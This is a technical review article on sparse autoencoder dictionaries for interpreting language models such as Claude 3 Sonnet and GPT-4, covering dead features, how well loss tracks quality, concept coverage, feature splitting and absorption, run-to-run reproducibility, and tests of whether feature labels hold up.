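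3. Add the squared error of that prediction to the loss, with a small weight such as 1/32.

Like ghost grads, AuxK gives dead features a training signal, and it adds only about 10% to the computation. With both changes, the number of dead features rose early in training and then generally fell. In the 16-million-feature dictionary for GPT-4, only 7% were dead at the end. That leaves about 15 million live features, more than in Anthropic's 34M dictionary, which was twice as large.

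The comparison is imperfect because the two companies studied different models at different depths and used different types of autoencoder. The L1 penalty also doesn't explain the whole difference. Gao and colleagues trained L1 autoencoders for comparison, using resampling on GPT-2 small and Anthropic's April method on GPT-4, and these generally had few dead features too.

A feature that fires isn't necessarily a good one, either. Gao and colleagues say that many of the features they found, especially in GPT-4, did not yet have a single clear meaning. When they replaced GPT-4's activations with the reconstructions from their largest dictionary, the model predicted text about as well as one trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. The same dictionary scores 98.2% on "loss recovered", so a high score on that measure can accompany a large drop in performance.

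Anthropic's later recipe, from January 2025, addresses both the starting weights and the missing slope. It scales down the encoder's starting weights as the dictionary grows, which cancels the overshoot calculated above. It also sets each feature's starting bias so that about 10,000 features fire on each activation, whatever the dictionary's size. In a 34M dictionary, each feature would then initially fire on 0.03% of activations instead of about half. Finally, a small penalty on features that don't fire gives them a slope to train on. The team called this penalty extremely helpful against dead features but published no rates for them.

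Dead features remain a problem. *SynthSAEBench* tested BatchTopK autoencoders, which let the number of active features vary from token to token, and Matryoshka autoencoders, which train several nested dictionaries at once. When limited to about 15 active features per input, both types, especially Matryoshka, had more dead features, even with an auxiliary loss meant to revive them.

### Is the loss a good guide?

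The scaling laws are useful only if dictionaries with lower loss are better. Templeton and colleagues found that low-loss dictionaries tended to have interpretable features and fewer dead ones, but they called the loss an imperfect measure and had "little confidence that it is optimal". Bricken and colleagues had earlier looked for a single satisfactory measure of quality and not found one. In the April post, which tested the scaling method on a small four-layer model, Anthropic warned that the link between loss and useful features might break down at a large enough scale, and the Sonnet runs were much larger than those tests.

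The strongest support comes from OpenAI, where Gao and colleagues checked whether individual features could separate the classes in 61 labelled datasets, whether simple text patterns could predict when a feature fired, and whether removing a feature affected only a few output tokens. Larger dictionaries generally did better on all three measures. But most of that evidence comes from GPT-2 small, and testing with labelled datasets relies on researchers already knowing what the features should be.

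Researchers can't judge a dictionary by its loss alone. Gao and colleagues point out that a dictionary with unlimited features could devote one to every possible activation. It would reconstruct every activation perfectly with a single active feature, but researchers would learn nothing from it about the model's structure. Anthropic had a milder form of this problem in its experiments with the tanh penalty. The team traced the dictionaries' poor interpretability to features that fired too often, some on more than 10% of inputs.

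Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, worked out how a real dictionary might drift in that direction. They treat training as a choice about how many dictionary features to assign to each thing the model represents. If everything is a simple on/off concept, each concept needs only one feature. The dictionary then learns the most frequent concepts first, and the loss falls as a power law, provided the concept frequencies also follow one. This part of their account matches the Sonnet results.

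The problem arises when the model represents something as a curve or surface (a manifold), such as the circle for days of the week. An autoencoder with an L1 penalty can cover a circle with dozens of features, each firing on a short arc, and every extra feature lowers the loss a little. If the circle is common enough, adding these features can lower the loss more than learning a rare concept would.

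Whether the number of concepts found grows in proportion to dictionary size depends on two numbers, α and β. The frequency of the i-th most common concept is assumed to be proportional to 1/i^(1+α), and the loss on a manifold is assumed to fall as 1/n^β when n features cover it. If β is greater than α, the growth is proportional. If β is smaller, the number of concepts grows only as dictionary size raised to the power (1 + β)/(1 + α). With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, a dictionary ten times as large would find only about five times as many concepts. In one simulation with a single manifold, a dictionary of 100 million features found only 3 million concepts, and the rest of its features covered the manifold. All of those features would be alive, and the loss would still follow a smooth power law, so neither the scaling curves nor the dead-feature counts for Sonnet could rule out this outcome.

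Michaud and colleagues don't claim that real dictionaries behave this way. From the firing rates in published dictionaries for Gemma 2, they estimate α at roughly 0.5 to 0.7, though other ways of estimating it give lower values. They got β values near 0.05 only for artificial surfaces on which every point has the same strength. When they let the strength vary, as it seems to in real models, the autoencoder stopped benefiting from extra features after about two per dimension. The Gemma dictionaries also contained few of the near-duplicate directions that heavy tiling should produce. On balance, this evidence makes the extreme case unlikely but doesn't exclude a milder version, and nobody has run the check on Sonnet's dictionaries.

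A low loss may also be a poor signal for when to stop training. *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, a 2026 conference paper, reports that for a small transformer trained on modular arithmetic, the reconstruction loss levelled off after 20 passes through the data, while the learned directions kept becoming more reproducible for more than 1,000. Resampling dead features briefly made the directions more reproducible, but the gain later disappeared. The Sonnet team used each activation only once and chose the length of its largest run by the loss, so a second run might have reached a similar loss with a noticeably different set of features.

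## How many of the model's concepts the dictionaries covered

Even with about 11.7 million living features, the 34M dictionary could be missing many of Sonnet's concepts. To check, Templeton and colleagues took families of concepts whose members are easy to list, such as cities or chemical elements, and looked for a feature for each member.

### The coverage test

The test had three steps:

1. Give the model a prompt that ends with the concept, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and record which features fire on the last token.
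2. Take the five that fire most strongly and have Sonnet describe each one from the texts that activate it.
3. Have a person judge whether any description singles out the concept, or part of it, as the main thing the feature responds to.

The description "mid-20th-century physicists such as Feynman" would fail the third step, but it would barely pass with "especially" in place of "such as". The 4M dictionary has a feature for Feynman, 4M/850812.

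Sonnet could list all of London's boroughs when asked and could name tens of streets in many of them. But in the 34M dictionary, the team found features for only about 60% of the boroughs, so Sonnet knew about some that had no feature of their own there.

The test can err in both directions. It checks only the top five features, although as many as 300 may be active on an average token, so it would count a borough as missing if its feature ranked sixth. A pass shows only that the feature fires on one prompt, and it may not fire on other mentions of the same place.

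A concept can also be present in the reconstruction without having its own feature. Templeton and colleagues note that one feature for large cities that aren't capitals and another for places in New York state would together identify New York City. The 60% therefore measures the share of boroughs with their own feature, not how much information about London the dictionary kept.

### Rarer concepts need larger dictionaries

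To find out what determines whether a concept gets a feature, the team tested 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. They chose single-word names with few other meanings and a wide range of frequencies. To estimate how common each name was, they searched text similar to the dictionaries' training data for the name with a space on either side. This count is crude because it includes the verb "lead" with the metal and misses any name followed by a comma.

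Elements that the text mentioned often almost always had a feature, while rarely mentioned ones did not. Larger dictionaries had features for rarer concepts, and the threshold was similar in all four categories. It also followed a simple rule: a concept becomes more than 50% likely to have its own feature at a frequency slightly below

1 / (number of living features)

A concept had about an even chance of having its own feature in the 1M dictionary if it appeared about once in a million tokens, and in the 34M dictionary if it appeared about once in 12 million. When the team multiplied each concept's frequency by the dictionary's number of living features, the curves relating frequency to the chance of having a feature nearly coincided for the three dictionaries.

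Templeton and colleagues speculate that the rule comes from Zipf's law, a pattern in which the n-th most common item has a frequency proportional to 1/n. If a dictionary with N living features learns roughly the N most common concepts, the rarest of them has a frequency proportional to 1/N.

The autoencoders were trained on text very similar to Sonnet's own training data, so it's unclear which of the two datasets matters. The autoencoders' data may have contained too few examples of the rare concepts, in which case adding text about those concepts would help. But if Sonnet itself represents them only weakly, the extra text might make little difference.

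The rule also gives a sense of how easily the team could have counted a rare but working feature as dead. As an illustration, assume that a feature fires only when its concept's name appears, that mentions occur independently of one another, and that the concept's frequency is exactly one over the number of living features. The table shows what to expect in the team's sample of 10 million tokens:

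| Dictionary | Concept appears once in | Expected mentions in sample | Chance of no mention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1M | 1.03 million tokens | 9.7 | 0.006% |
| 4M | 2.7 million tokens | 3.7 | 2.5% |
| 34M | 11.7 million tokens | 0.85 | 43% |

In the 34M dictionary, a working feature at the threshold would have a 43% chance of being counted as dead. The true chance could be higher, because mentions of a rare subject tend to cluster in a few documents, or lower, because many features also fire on descriptions of the subject that don't include its name. A longer sample would probably have revealed more live features, which would slightly change the rule.

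### What a complete list would cost

Templeton and colleagues thought it "quite likely" that they were orders of magnitude short of finding all the features, even in the one layer they studied. They had no estimate of the total and wondered whether thinking in terms of a full set was "even the right frame".

The frequency rule gives a rough estimate of the compute needed to cover rarer concepts. To have a good chance of containing a feature for a concept that appears once in a billion tokens, a dictionary needs about a billion live features, or 85 times as many as the 34M dictionary had. If each concept must also appear some fixed number of times in the autoencoder's training data, the data has to grow by the same factor. Compute would then grow about 7,300-fold, or about 1,500-fold if the data had to grow only as fast as in OpenAI's GPT-4 runs. Both figures assume that the share of dead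 features stops rising with dictionary size.

That is for a single layer, and Templeton and colleagues wrote that finding all the features in all layers would take much more compute than training the model, so the field would need far more efficient algorithms. They suggested reducing the compute needed to run autoencoders, perhaps with a "mixture of experts" design that uses only part of the network for each input. They also suggested using gradient information to learn rare features from less data.

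### Neighbourhoods and feature splitting

The dictionaries' features also have a geometry. The team measured how close two features are by their cosine similarity, which is 1 if their directions are identical and 0 if they are at right angles. They then explored the surroundings of three features:

- **Golden Gate Bridge (34M/31164353).** The closest features include other places in San Francisco, such as Alcatraz and the Presidio. Lake Tahoe and Yosemite are further away, and tourist regions abroad, such as the Isle of Skye, are further still.
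- **Immunology (1M/533737).** One cluster concerns people with weakened immune systems. In one direction from it are specific diseases and then the organs involved in immunity, and in another are antibodies and vaccines. Legal and social immunity form a separate group.
- **Inner conflict (1M/284095).** There are no clean clusters here, but features for balancing trade-offs are near those for opposing principles and legal conflict, and far from those for guilt and emotional struggle.

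The team picked these examples by hand, and the published maps reduce a space of many dimensions to two, so the exact layout shouldn't be taken too seriously. Still, this much order would be hard to explain if the directions were arbitrary.

All three dictionaries describe the same activations, so the team could also compare their feature directions. The 1M dictionary has one feature for San Francisco in this neighbourhood, the 4M dictionary has two, and the 34M dictionary has eleven more specific ones. This is called feature splitting, and Bricken and colleagues had already seen it in their one-layer model. Larger dictionaries also add subjects, such as a group of earthquake features near the bridge feature in the 4M and 34M dictionaries. The team found nothing related among the closest features from the 1M dictionary.

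Splitting makes it harder to say what a larger dictionary has gained, since going from one San Francisco feature to eleven adds detail about a subject the smaller dictionary already covered. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) distinguished new information from finer detail by adding features from a larger dictionary to a smaller one, one at a time. A feature that improved the reconstruction carried new information, while one that made it worse duplicated information the smaller dictionary already had.

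They tried this on eight dictionaries for GPT-2 small, with 768 to 98,304 features, and two for Gemma 2 2B. In the GPT-2 dictionary with 1,536 features, 657 had no close counterpart in the dictionary with 768. One of these responded to the phrase "make sure". The other 879 features mostly overlapped with those in the smaller dictionary.

Some of the overlapping features resembled *several* features in the smaller dictionary. The sparsity penalty explains this. If a model represents three colours and three shapes, a small dictionary can use six features, two of which fire for a blue square. A larger dictionary can use nine, one for each combination, so that only one has to fire. The larger dictionary is sparser but contains no new information, and it may have no feature for "blue".

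Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second autoencoder on the feature directions of a 49,152-feature dictionary. This autoencoder split a feature for Albert Einstein into parts for science, famous people, space, Germany, electricity and words beginning with a capital E. They also gave GPT-4o-mini descriptions of a feature's parts and asked it to pick the matching feature from five options. GPT-4o-mini was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

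Sonnet's 4M dictionary has an Einstein feature, and a coverage test would count Einstein as one concept found. Leask and colleagues argue that no dictionary size gives a "canonical" set of features, which would be unique and complete and contain only features that can't be broken down further. They argue that small dictionaries miss some features and that large ones include features made up of simpler ones. Leask and colleagues advise researchers to try several sizes and use whichever suits the task.

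The evidence that small dictionaries are incomplete is stronger than the evidence that large ones are full of compounds. The second autoencoder explained only 55% of the variance in the feature directions, so an Einstein feature may contain something that its listed parts do not. Even if a direction can be split into parts, the model might still use it as a unit. Leask and colleagues also note that they studied only two models and no dictionaries as large as Sonnet's.

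### Features with holes in them

In ordinary splitting, the narrower features together still cover what the broad one did. It is worse when the broad feature remains but stops firing on some of its cases. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) named this problem feature absorption.

It can occur whenever one concept implies another. The word "short" always starts with S, for example. Suppose that "short" and "starts with S" have directions at right angles and that both are present with strength 10. Under the Sonnet loss, with λ = 5, two separate features would cost 5 × (10 + 10) = 100 in penalty. A single feature pointing between the two directions would need a strength of √(10² + 10²), or 14.1, and would cost only 71. Both options reconstruct the activation equally well. Training therefore favours a "short" feature that also contains "starts with S", and a "starts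 with S" feature that stays silent on the word "short". (Shrinkage changes the exact costs but not which option is cheaper.)

Chanin and colleagues confirmed the cause of absorption using artificial data with four known features. The autoencoder recovered all four perfectly when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared when one feature could occur only together with another.

They then looked for it in Gemma 2 2B, using dictionaries published by Google DeepMind. One feature seemed to detect words starting with S, with an F1 score of 0.81 as a classifier, where 1 is perfect. But it didn't fire on "short", even though the model could spell the word. Instead, a different feature fired, one that responds to "short", "SHORT" and similar tokens. Its direction was only slightly aligned with "starts with S", but it fired about five times as strongly as the main feature normally would,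 so it added about as much of that direction as the main feature would have.

To check that the model was using this information, Chanin and colleagues set features to zero and measured how much worse the model became at naming a word's first letter. For the word "short", removing the "short" feature had by far the largest effect. When they took the "starts with S" component out of that feature before removing it, the removal had no significant effect.

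They found absorption in every dictionary they tested, including hundreds of published ones, and found more of it in wider and sparser dictionaries. They think their measure underestimates the problem because it counts only cases in which the main feature does not activate at all and one other feature clearly takes its place.

First letters are a convenient test because the right answer is always clear, but most people want to find other things in a model. At least one example involves meaning. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) describes a small model trained on children's stories. A dictionary with 300 features had one for female words, which fired on "she", "girl" and names such as Lily and Sue. In a dictionary with 1,000 features, the corresponding feature no longer fired on "Lily" or "Sue", because each name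 now had its own feature.

Absorption probably affects Sonnet's dictionaries too. They are very wide, and Chanin and colleagues found absorption in autoencoders with the same type of penalty on two other models, Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. Templeton and colleagues' coverage test could easily miss it, because the test used the concept's own name in a single prompt, and a feature could fire on that prompt but fail to fire on other text about the concept.

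### Nested dictionaries

Bussmann and colleagues developed Matryoshka autoencoders, named after Russian nesting dolls, to prevent these problems. The version they trained for Gemma 2 2B has 65,536 features. During training, the first 2,048 features must reconstruct the activation on their own, and so must the first 6,144, the first 14,336, the first 30,720 and the full set. The loss is the sum of the five reconstruction errors.

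This removes most of the incentive for absorption. When only the first 2,048 features are available, there may be no room for one that detects "short", so the general feature has to fire on that word or the reconstruction gets worse. Later features can add detail, but they can't replace the general feature without raising the error of the smaller sets.

With 40 active features per token, the results were:

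| | Matryoshka | BatchTopK, same size |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Features needed per first letter | 1 | 3 |
| Variance explained | 70% | 72% |

Matryoshka dictionaries were also better at isolating concepts, so removing the features for one concept had less effect on others. They improved or held steady on almost all measures as dictionary size rose from 4,000 to 65,000 features, while other designs often got worse. They took about 50% longer to train.

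Bussmann and colleagues conclude that absorption comes from a short-sighted training objective and isn't a fundamental limit. Their evidence on absorption is good, but it's less certain that the benefits would last at Sonnet's scale, since the 34M dictionary was 512 times as large as their largest. The method also doesn't settle which features a dictionary should contain. According to *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), the nested design doesn't guarantee that separate training runs will find the same useful features.

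### Different runs find different features

A list of the model's concepts should not depend on the random numbers used to start training. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this by training pairs of autoencoders on the same data in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. An algorithm then paired each feature in one dictionary with a feature in the other to maximize the overall similarity of the pairs. Paulo and Belrose counted a feature as shared if matching by encoder weights and matching by decoder weights gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 for each.

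Two runs on Pythia 160M, with 32,768 features each, shared only 42% of their features, so a second run would add about 19,000 features that the first lacked. Even with nine runs, about 35% of the features in a typical dictionary appeared in none of the others. Two runs on Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features each, shared only 30%.

The unshared features scored lower on average in an automated interpretability test, but some had clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A single run can therefore miss interpretable features.

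Anthropic reported only one run at each size, so it's hard to say how much two 34M dictionaries for Sonnet would overlap. Paulo and Belrose found that autoencoders with an L1 penalty, the kind Anthropic used, were more consistent than TopK ones. Earlier studies of small L1 dictionaries for GPT-2 had reported that more than 90% of features were shared. But overlap fell with dictionary size and rose with longer training. The 34M dictionary was 256 times as large as the one for Llama, and its training probably stopped well short of convergence.

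The missing features may matter less than one would expect from their number. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) estimated how likely each feature was to reappear in similar form in another run. The stable features accounted for most of the ability to reconstruct activations and preserve the model's predictions. The unstable ones had little effect individually, and most responded to rare surface patterns in the text.

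The unstable features were not simply noise, either. Gerasimov and colleagues found that, in artificial data where a true feature spanned several dimensions, different runs could recover the same subspace but divide it into different features. The same may happen with the circle that GPT-2 uses for the days of the week. Two dictionaries could both cover the circle but have few features in common, because the training objective doesn't determine where around it each feature sits. Comparing their features one by one would then make the dictionaries look more different than they are.

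## Testing whether a feature means what its label says

A feature's label is only a guess from the texts on which the feature fires. "Golden Gate Bridge" is therefore a hypothesis about feature 34M/31164353, and Templeton and colleagues try to establish two claims about each label:

- When the feature is active, the concept is reliably present in the text.
- Changing the feature's activation changes the model's behaviour in a way that fits the label.

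The second claim needs experiments that alter the model as it runs. Researchers can test the first by recording when the feature fires.

The first claim is about specificity, the likelihood that the concept is present when the feature fires. Sensitivity is the likelihood that the feature fires when the concept is present. (Anthropic's "specificity" is closer to what doctors call positive predictive value than to what they call specificity.) A feature can do well on one and badly on the other. Suppose that 1,000 passages in a collection mention a bridge, and that a feature labelled "bridges" fires on 200 passages, 190 of which mention one. Its specificity is 95%, but its sensitivity is only 19%. Someone who read only those 200 passages would think the label was excellent.

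### Scoring four features

Bricken and colleagues could check their Arabic feature of 2023 by computer, because the characters themselves show whether a text is in Arabic script. There is no such test for a discussion of neuroscience. For Sonnet, the team instead asked Claude 3 Opus, a larger Anthropic model, to compare each feature's description with the text on which it fired:

| Score | Meaning |
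|---|---|
| 0 | The feature is irrelevant to the whole passage |
| 1 | It is only vaguely related to the passage, or related to a part far from the highlighted text |
| 2 | It is loosely related to the highlighted text, or related to the text nearby |
| 3 | It cleanly identifies the highlighted text |

Opus scored about 1,000 activations for each of four features: the Golden Gate Bridge, brain sciences (34M/9493533), tourist attractions (1M/887839) and transit infrastructure (1M/3), which fires on trains, ferries, tunnels and even wormholes. The team also checked some examples by hand.

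Opus judged all the strong activations to be highly consistent with the labels. Its scores fell as activations got weaker, as they had for the Arabic feature. The bridge feature activates weakly on other bridges and other San Francisco landmarks, and the transit feature activates weakly on mechanics' instructions about which through-holes to use for particular parts.

Templeton and colleagues offer several possible explanations:

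- Sonnet may use the strength of a feature to represent how confident it is that the concept is present.
- The feature may fire strongly on central examples and weakly on related ideas.
- The autoencoder may have failed to separate two features cleanly.
- Features that aren't quite at right angles may interfere with one another, as in the pentagon example.
- The label may be slightly wrong, in a way that shows up mainly at low activations.

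Only the first two explanations would mean that nothing is wrong with the feature or its label, and we can't tell from the scores which explanation is right. The team wasn't very worried, because the largest activations affect the model's behaviour most. They had also found that zeroing activations below a threshold could improve specificity without adding much reconstruction error. This is a reasonable defence of the features as parts of the model, but anyone using a feature as a detector has to choose a threshold, and the feature's reliability depends on that choice.

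The scoring method also doesn't detect labels that are too broad. If someone had labeled the bridge feature "landmarks in California", Opus would probably still have given high scores, since the bridge is a Californian landmark. Detecting the error requires texts about other Californian landmarks. The feature doesn't fire on them, though it would if the label were right.

### Other languages and images

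A feature that fires on "Golden Gate Bridge" could be detecting only those English words. To check, the team took the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages, including Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Russian, Vietnamese and Greek, and removed any English in parentheses. The bridge feature fired strongly on every sentence and had the highest average activation of any feature in the dictionary each time.

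This is good evidence against the simplest alternative, since the Chinese and Russian names have no letters in common with the English one. It's also a small test of sensitivity, but the test is easy because an encyclopedia's opening sentence names its subject and usually gives its location.

All four features also fired on relevant images, even though the team had trained the dictionaries only on text. This is more surprising than the result for languages, because the training text probably included other languages. The bridge feature was not fitted to pictures, so it can fire on a picture of the bridge only if Sonnet itself represents the picture partly along the same direction as the words. The published images were chosen for display, so they don't show how often this happens.

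### A feature for errors in code

The most careful investigation of a label concerns feature 1M/1013764. Templeton and colleagues chose programming because it allows precise statements about whether something is correct. They began with a short Python function that adds two numbers, `left` and `right`, but misspells the second as `rihgt` in its last line. The feature fired almost continuously on the misspelt name. Several labels would fit that result, so the team tested them in turn:

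| Input | Does the feature fire? | Label this counts against |
|---|---|---|
| The same misspelling in C and Scheme | Yes | Errors in Python |
| "turn rihgt" in English directions | No | Typing errors in general |
| `1 / 0` in Python | Yes | Typing errors in code |
| A request to print "hello" −1 times | Yes | Typing errors in code |

They then looked through the dictionary's training data and found that the feature fired on array overflows, attempts to write to a null pointer, function calls that passed a string instead of a number, and assertions of false statements such as 1 == 2. They concluded that it represents a broad variety of errors in code.

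It is still uncertain exactly what the feature responds to. With a count of −1, the loop in this example prints nothing and Python raises no error, so the feature seems to respond to input that makes no sense as well as to code that would crash. Many of the training data examples that activate it most strongly are code written to fail on purpose, such as calls to functions named `thisFunctionCrashes` and `hahahaICrash`. The feature may therefore partly detect signs that an error is expected.

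Templeton and colleagues don't claim that the feature covers every error, and they suspect that many other features represent other kinds of error. They also don't report how often the feature fires on correct code. Still, their method is much better than choosing a label after reading the top examples, because each test could have shown that the label was wrong.

### A feature for addition

Feature 1M/697189 fires on the names of functions that add numbers. If a program defines a function `bar` that returns x + y, the feature fires on "bar" when the program later calls it. The feature doesn't fire if `bar` returns x * y instead.

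Another test makes it unlikely that the feature merely detects nearby plus signs. The team wrote two programs that each define `foo`, which adds, and `goo`, which multiplies. In one program, `bar` calls `foo`, and in the other it calls `goo`. The programs are otherwise the same and contain the same plus sign, but the feature fires on `bar` only when it calls `foo`. To produce this pattern, Sonnet has to follow the call to work out what `bar` does.

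This is the paper's best evidence that a feature can represent something abstract, because the two inputs are almost identical and differ only in what the label describes. Clamping the code error and addition features also changed Sonnet's output in the ways one would expect from their labels, which is relevant to the second claim.

### Typical features, and a comparison with neurons

The team selected all the features described so far. Templeton and colleagues say they chose the first four for their straightforward interpretations, to make the scoring more reliable, and that these four aren't representative. With millions of features to choose from, a few impressive ones would be easy to find even in a poor dictionary.

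In response, the researchers compared randomly chosen features with neurons. The comparison also tests whether the autoencoder only rediscovers individual neurons, which researchers could have inspected without training it. This might happen because neurons in earlier layers write their outputs to the residual stream.

For a random subset of features in the 1M dictionary, the team computed the correlation between each feature's activations and those of every neuron in all earlier layers. For 82% of the features, even the best-matching neuron had a correlation of 0.3 or less. At 0.3, a linear prediction from the neuron would explain only 9% of the variance in the feature, so the best matches for the other 18% could still be weak. The team also examined what the best-matching neurons fired on for a random set of features, and found almost no resemblance in meaning between the neurons and the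 features.

To compare how understandable the two were, the team used automated interpretation, in which a language model both writes and tests the label:

1. Collect texts on which the feature fires, and record how strongly it fires on each token.
2. Show some of them to a model, here Claude 3 Opus, and ask it to explain what the feature responds to.
3. Give the model the explanation and some texts it hasn't seen, and ask it to predict the activations.
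4. Compare the predictions with the real activations.

A good explanation of a feature or neuron should help predict when it fires. Scaling Monosemanticity tested explanations this way for 100 random features and 100 random neurons, and the features scored significantly higher on average. Random features also scored higher than neurons from the previous layer on the 0-to-3 scale. When the researchers inspected 50 of each by hand, they found that the neurons typically fired in several unrelated contexts.

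This mostly answers the objection about selection, because interpretable features are common enough to raise the average of a random sample. But a sample of 100 features can easily miss rare problems. A fault that affects 1% of features has a 37% chance of not appearing in it, and 1% of the living features in the 34M dictionary is more than 100,000. Neurons are also a fairly weak baseline. The autoencoder is trained to use few features at a time, and a unit that rarely fires may be easier to describe whether or not it is important in the model.

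More recent research has made neurons look better than they did in 2024. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that explanations of a model's behaviour can be as sparse with neurons as with autoencoder features. On a standard subject-verb agreement test, about 100 neurons were enough to control the model's behaviour. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) cites evidence from a Qwen model that short descriptions of neurons can predict when they fire strongly.

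In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026), Mateusz Piotrowski of Anthropic studied transcoders, which are sparse networks trained to approximate what a layer computes. He found that some transcoder features closely match a single neuron, and that in late layers these features account for more than half of all feature activations. These features also reappear in different training runs, while the others vary more.

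None of this directly contradicts the result for Sonnet. Transcoders are trained to imitate a particular layer of neurons, so they have more opportunity to copy those neurons than an autoencoder trained on the residual stream does. A small set of neurons can also control a behaviour even if a neuron picked at random is hard to interpret. But the 2024 comparison no longer justifies the general conclusion that neurons are the wrong units to study.

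### Does the feature fire whenever the concept is present?

Templeton and colleagues said they had trouble measuring sensitivity. Measuring it requires a fair sample of texts about the concept, which is hard to write without bias. A feature may also represent something narrower than its label, and so fail to activate on texts that fit the label.

Two months later, Anthropic tried to measure it by searching existing text. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated how relevant each of the four concepts above was to 160,000 snippets of 128 tokens, from 0 to 10. The team then checked whether the concept's feature fired anywhere in the highly rated snippets. There were too few snippets about the Golden Gate Bridge to test that feature.

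The other three features mostly did not fire when their concept was present. The brain sciences feature missed a passage the model had rated 10, about how molecules inhibit the growth of nerve fibres. The transit feature missed a question about machines for boring tunnels, and the tourist attraction feature missed a description of Angkor Wat.

All three features ranked in roughly the top 0.1% to 10% of their dictionary by the number of relevant snippets they fired on. Even the top 0.1% of the 1M dictionary is about 1,000 features, so a high rank doesn't single out one feature. The features that fired on the most snippets were typically related to the concept, but sometimes less specific to it. For brain sciences, the top feature seemed to be about experimental methods in studies of people. The best result was for tourist attractions, where another feature, 1M/11480, which responds to the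 history of such places, fired on every snippet rated 9 or 10.

One possible cause is that the labels were too broad. The published top examples for "brain sciences" mostly show people recommending books on neuroscience or discussing whether to study it. A label such as "people talking about learning neuroscience" would fit these examples and also explain why the feature didn't fire on a technical passage about nerve fibres. Anthropic found other features that fire on some of the text this one misses, including one that fires very close to the word "brain", where the original feature often doesn't.

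If several narrow features each cover part of a broad concept, the dictionary may represent the concept well even though no single feature does. But the team couldn't account for every clear instance this way. They wrote that, in the worst case, the dictionaries may not capture the breadth of what Sonnet knows about important topics. Feature absorption could also produce such gaps.

A month later, Anthropic reported that the problem was common. The team often found that a feature fired on one prompt but not on another that its label fitted equally well. A "flower" feature, for instance, might respond to a description of one kind of flower but not another. The team built a test around this problem:

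1. Claude writes two sentences that are as similar as possible, except that only one contains a given concept.
2. The team finds features that fire on just one of the two.
3. Claude reads the top examples for one of these features and predicts which sentence it fired on.

In a second test, Claude reads the top examples for two features and decides which feature fired on a new text. If it can't, the two labels probably don't capture what distinguishes the features. Both tests are harder than the 0-to-3 scale because the wrong answer is also plausible. Anthropic used them to compare autoencoder designs on a different model, so neither test produced a score for the Sonnet dictionaries.

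The team also tried to label features without looking at any examples. They gave a model a prompt such as "The meaning of the word X is", added the feature's direction to the activations at "X", and let the model finish the sentence. This sometimes worked on Claude 3 Sonnet, mainly for features from early layers. For a feature that fires on "sheet" in discussions of spreadsheets, the model described a thin, flat piece of material such as paper, which fits the word but misses the spreadsheet context. The method worked less often on larger models, so it is not yet a strong check on the other labels.

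In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) measured a feature's sensitivity without using its label. They gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 texts on which the feature fired and asked for 10 new ones like them. Sensitivity is the share of the new texts on which the feature fires, so a bad label can't explain any misses.

They applied this to a dictionary with about a million features for Gemma 2 2B. Of 1,347 features with an automated interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 (about 6%) had poor sensitivity, firing on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 of those fired on a fifth or fewer. Flaws in the new texts do not explain most of these failures. Human judges rated 79% of 62 texts that had failed to activate their feature as indistinguishable from the real examples, compared with 83% of texts that had activated it.

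Six per cent is far better than Anthropic's result, but Tian and colleagues tested whether a feature fires on texts like its own examples, while Anthropic tested whether it fires on texts that fit its label. The gap between the results supports the view that many failures come from broad labels rather than erratic features, although the models and dictionaries also differ.

For Sonnet, 6% could easily be too low:

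- Tian and colleagues could test only features that fired often and still fired when they shortened the text. This excluded 79% of the features they had sampled from the widest dictionaries.
- Average sensitivity fell as dictionaries grew, from 0.92–0.94 with 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 with a million. The largest Sonnet dictionary is 32 times wider still.
- Autoencoders with the ordinary ReLU design, which Anthropic used for Sonnet, were among the least sensitive types.

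The problem may be smaller in Sonnet, because dictionaries with more active features per token were somewhat more sensitive, and Sonnet's may have had nearly 300. But nobody has published this test for Sonnet, so the size of the problem there is unknown. Because of this problem, when a feature labelled "deception" doesn't activate, that is weak evidence that Sonnet isn't representing deception.

### Good scores from random networks

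A more basic objection is that a dictionary can get good interpretability scores without having found anything the model learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They replaced all the weights with random numbers with the same mean and variance, then trained autoencoders on the randomized models. A model with random weights can't do anything useful with language, so its features shouldn't represent learned concepts.

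A language model then wrote a label for each of 100 features per autoencoder and used the label to judge whether the feature had fired on the marked tokens in a text. In many settings, the scores for random models were close to those for trained ones. Scores fell almost to chance when the researchers gave every token a new random vector each time it appeared, so an overly easy test doesn't explain the similarity.

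The likely reason is that a random network still carries information about its input. The same word starts as the same vector each time, and random layers change that vector without erasing it. An autoencoder can then learn a feature for a particular word, and "fires on the word *river*" is an easy label to write and test. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activations were spread over different tokens. The spread grew in later layers of trained models, as one would expect if features became more abstract, while features in random models still responded to one or a few tokens.

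This seems to conflict with the earlier result from Bricken and colleagues, whose dictionary for a one-layer model with shuffled weights made little sense apart from its single-token features. Heap and colleagues also found relatively low scores for random versions of small models, but the gap between random and trained models narrowed as the models grew. This is a problem for the Sonnet comparison, because Sonnet is probably much larger than any of these models and Templeton and colleagues report no test with random weights. Their comparison of 100 features with 100 neurons shows that features are easier to describe, but not how much of that advantage comes from what Sonnet learned.

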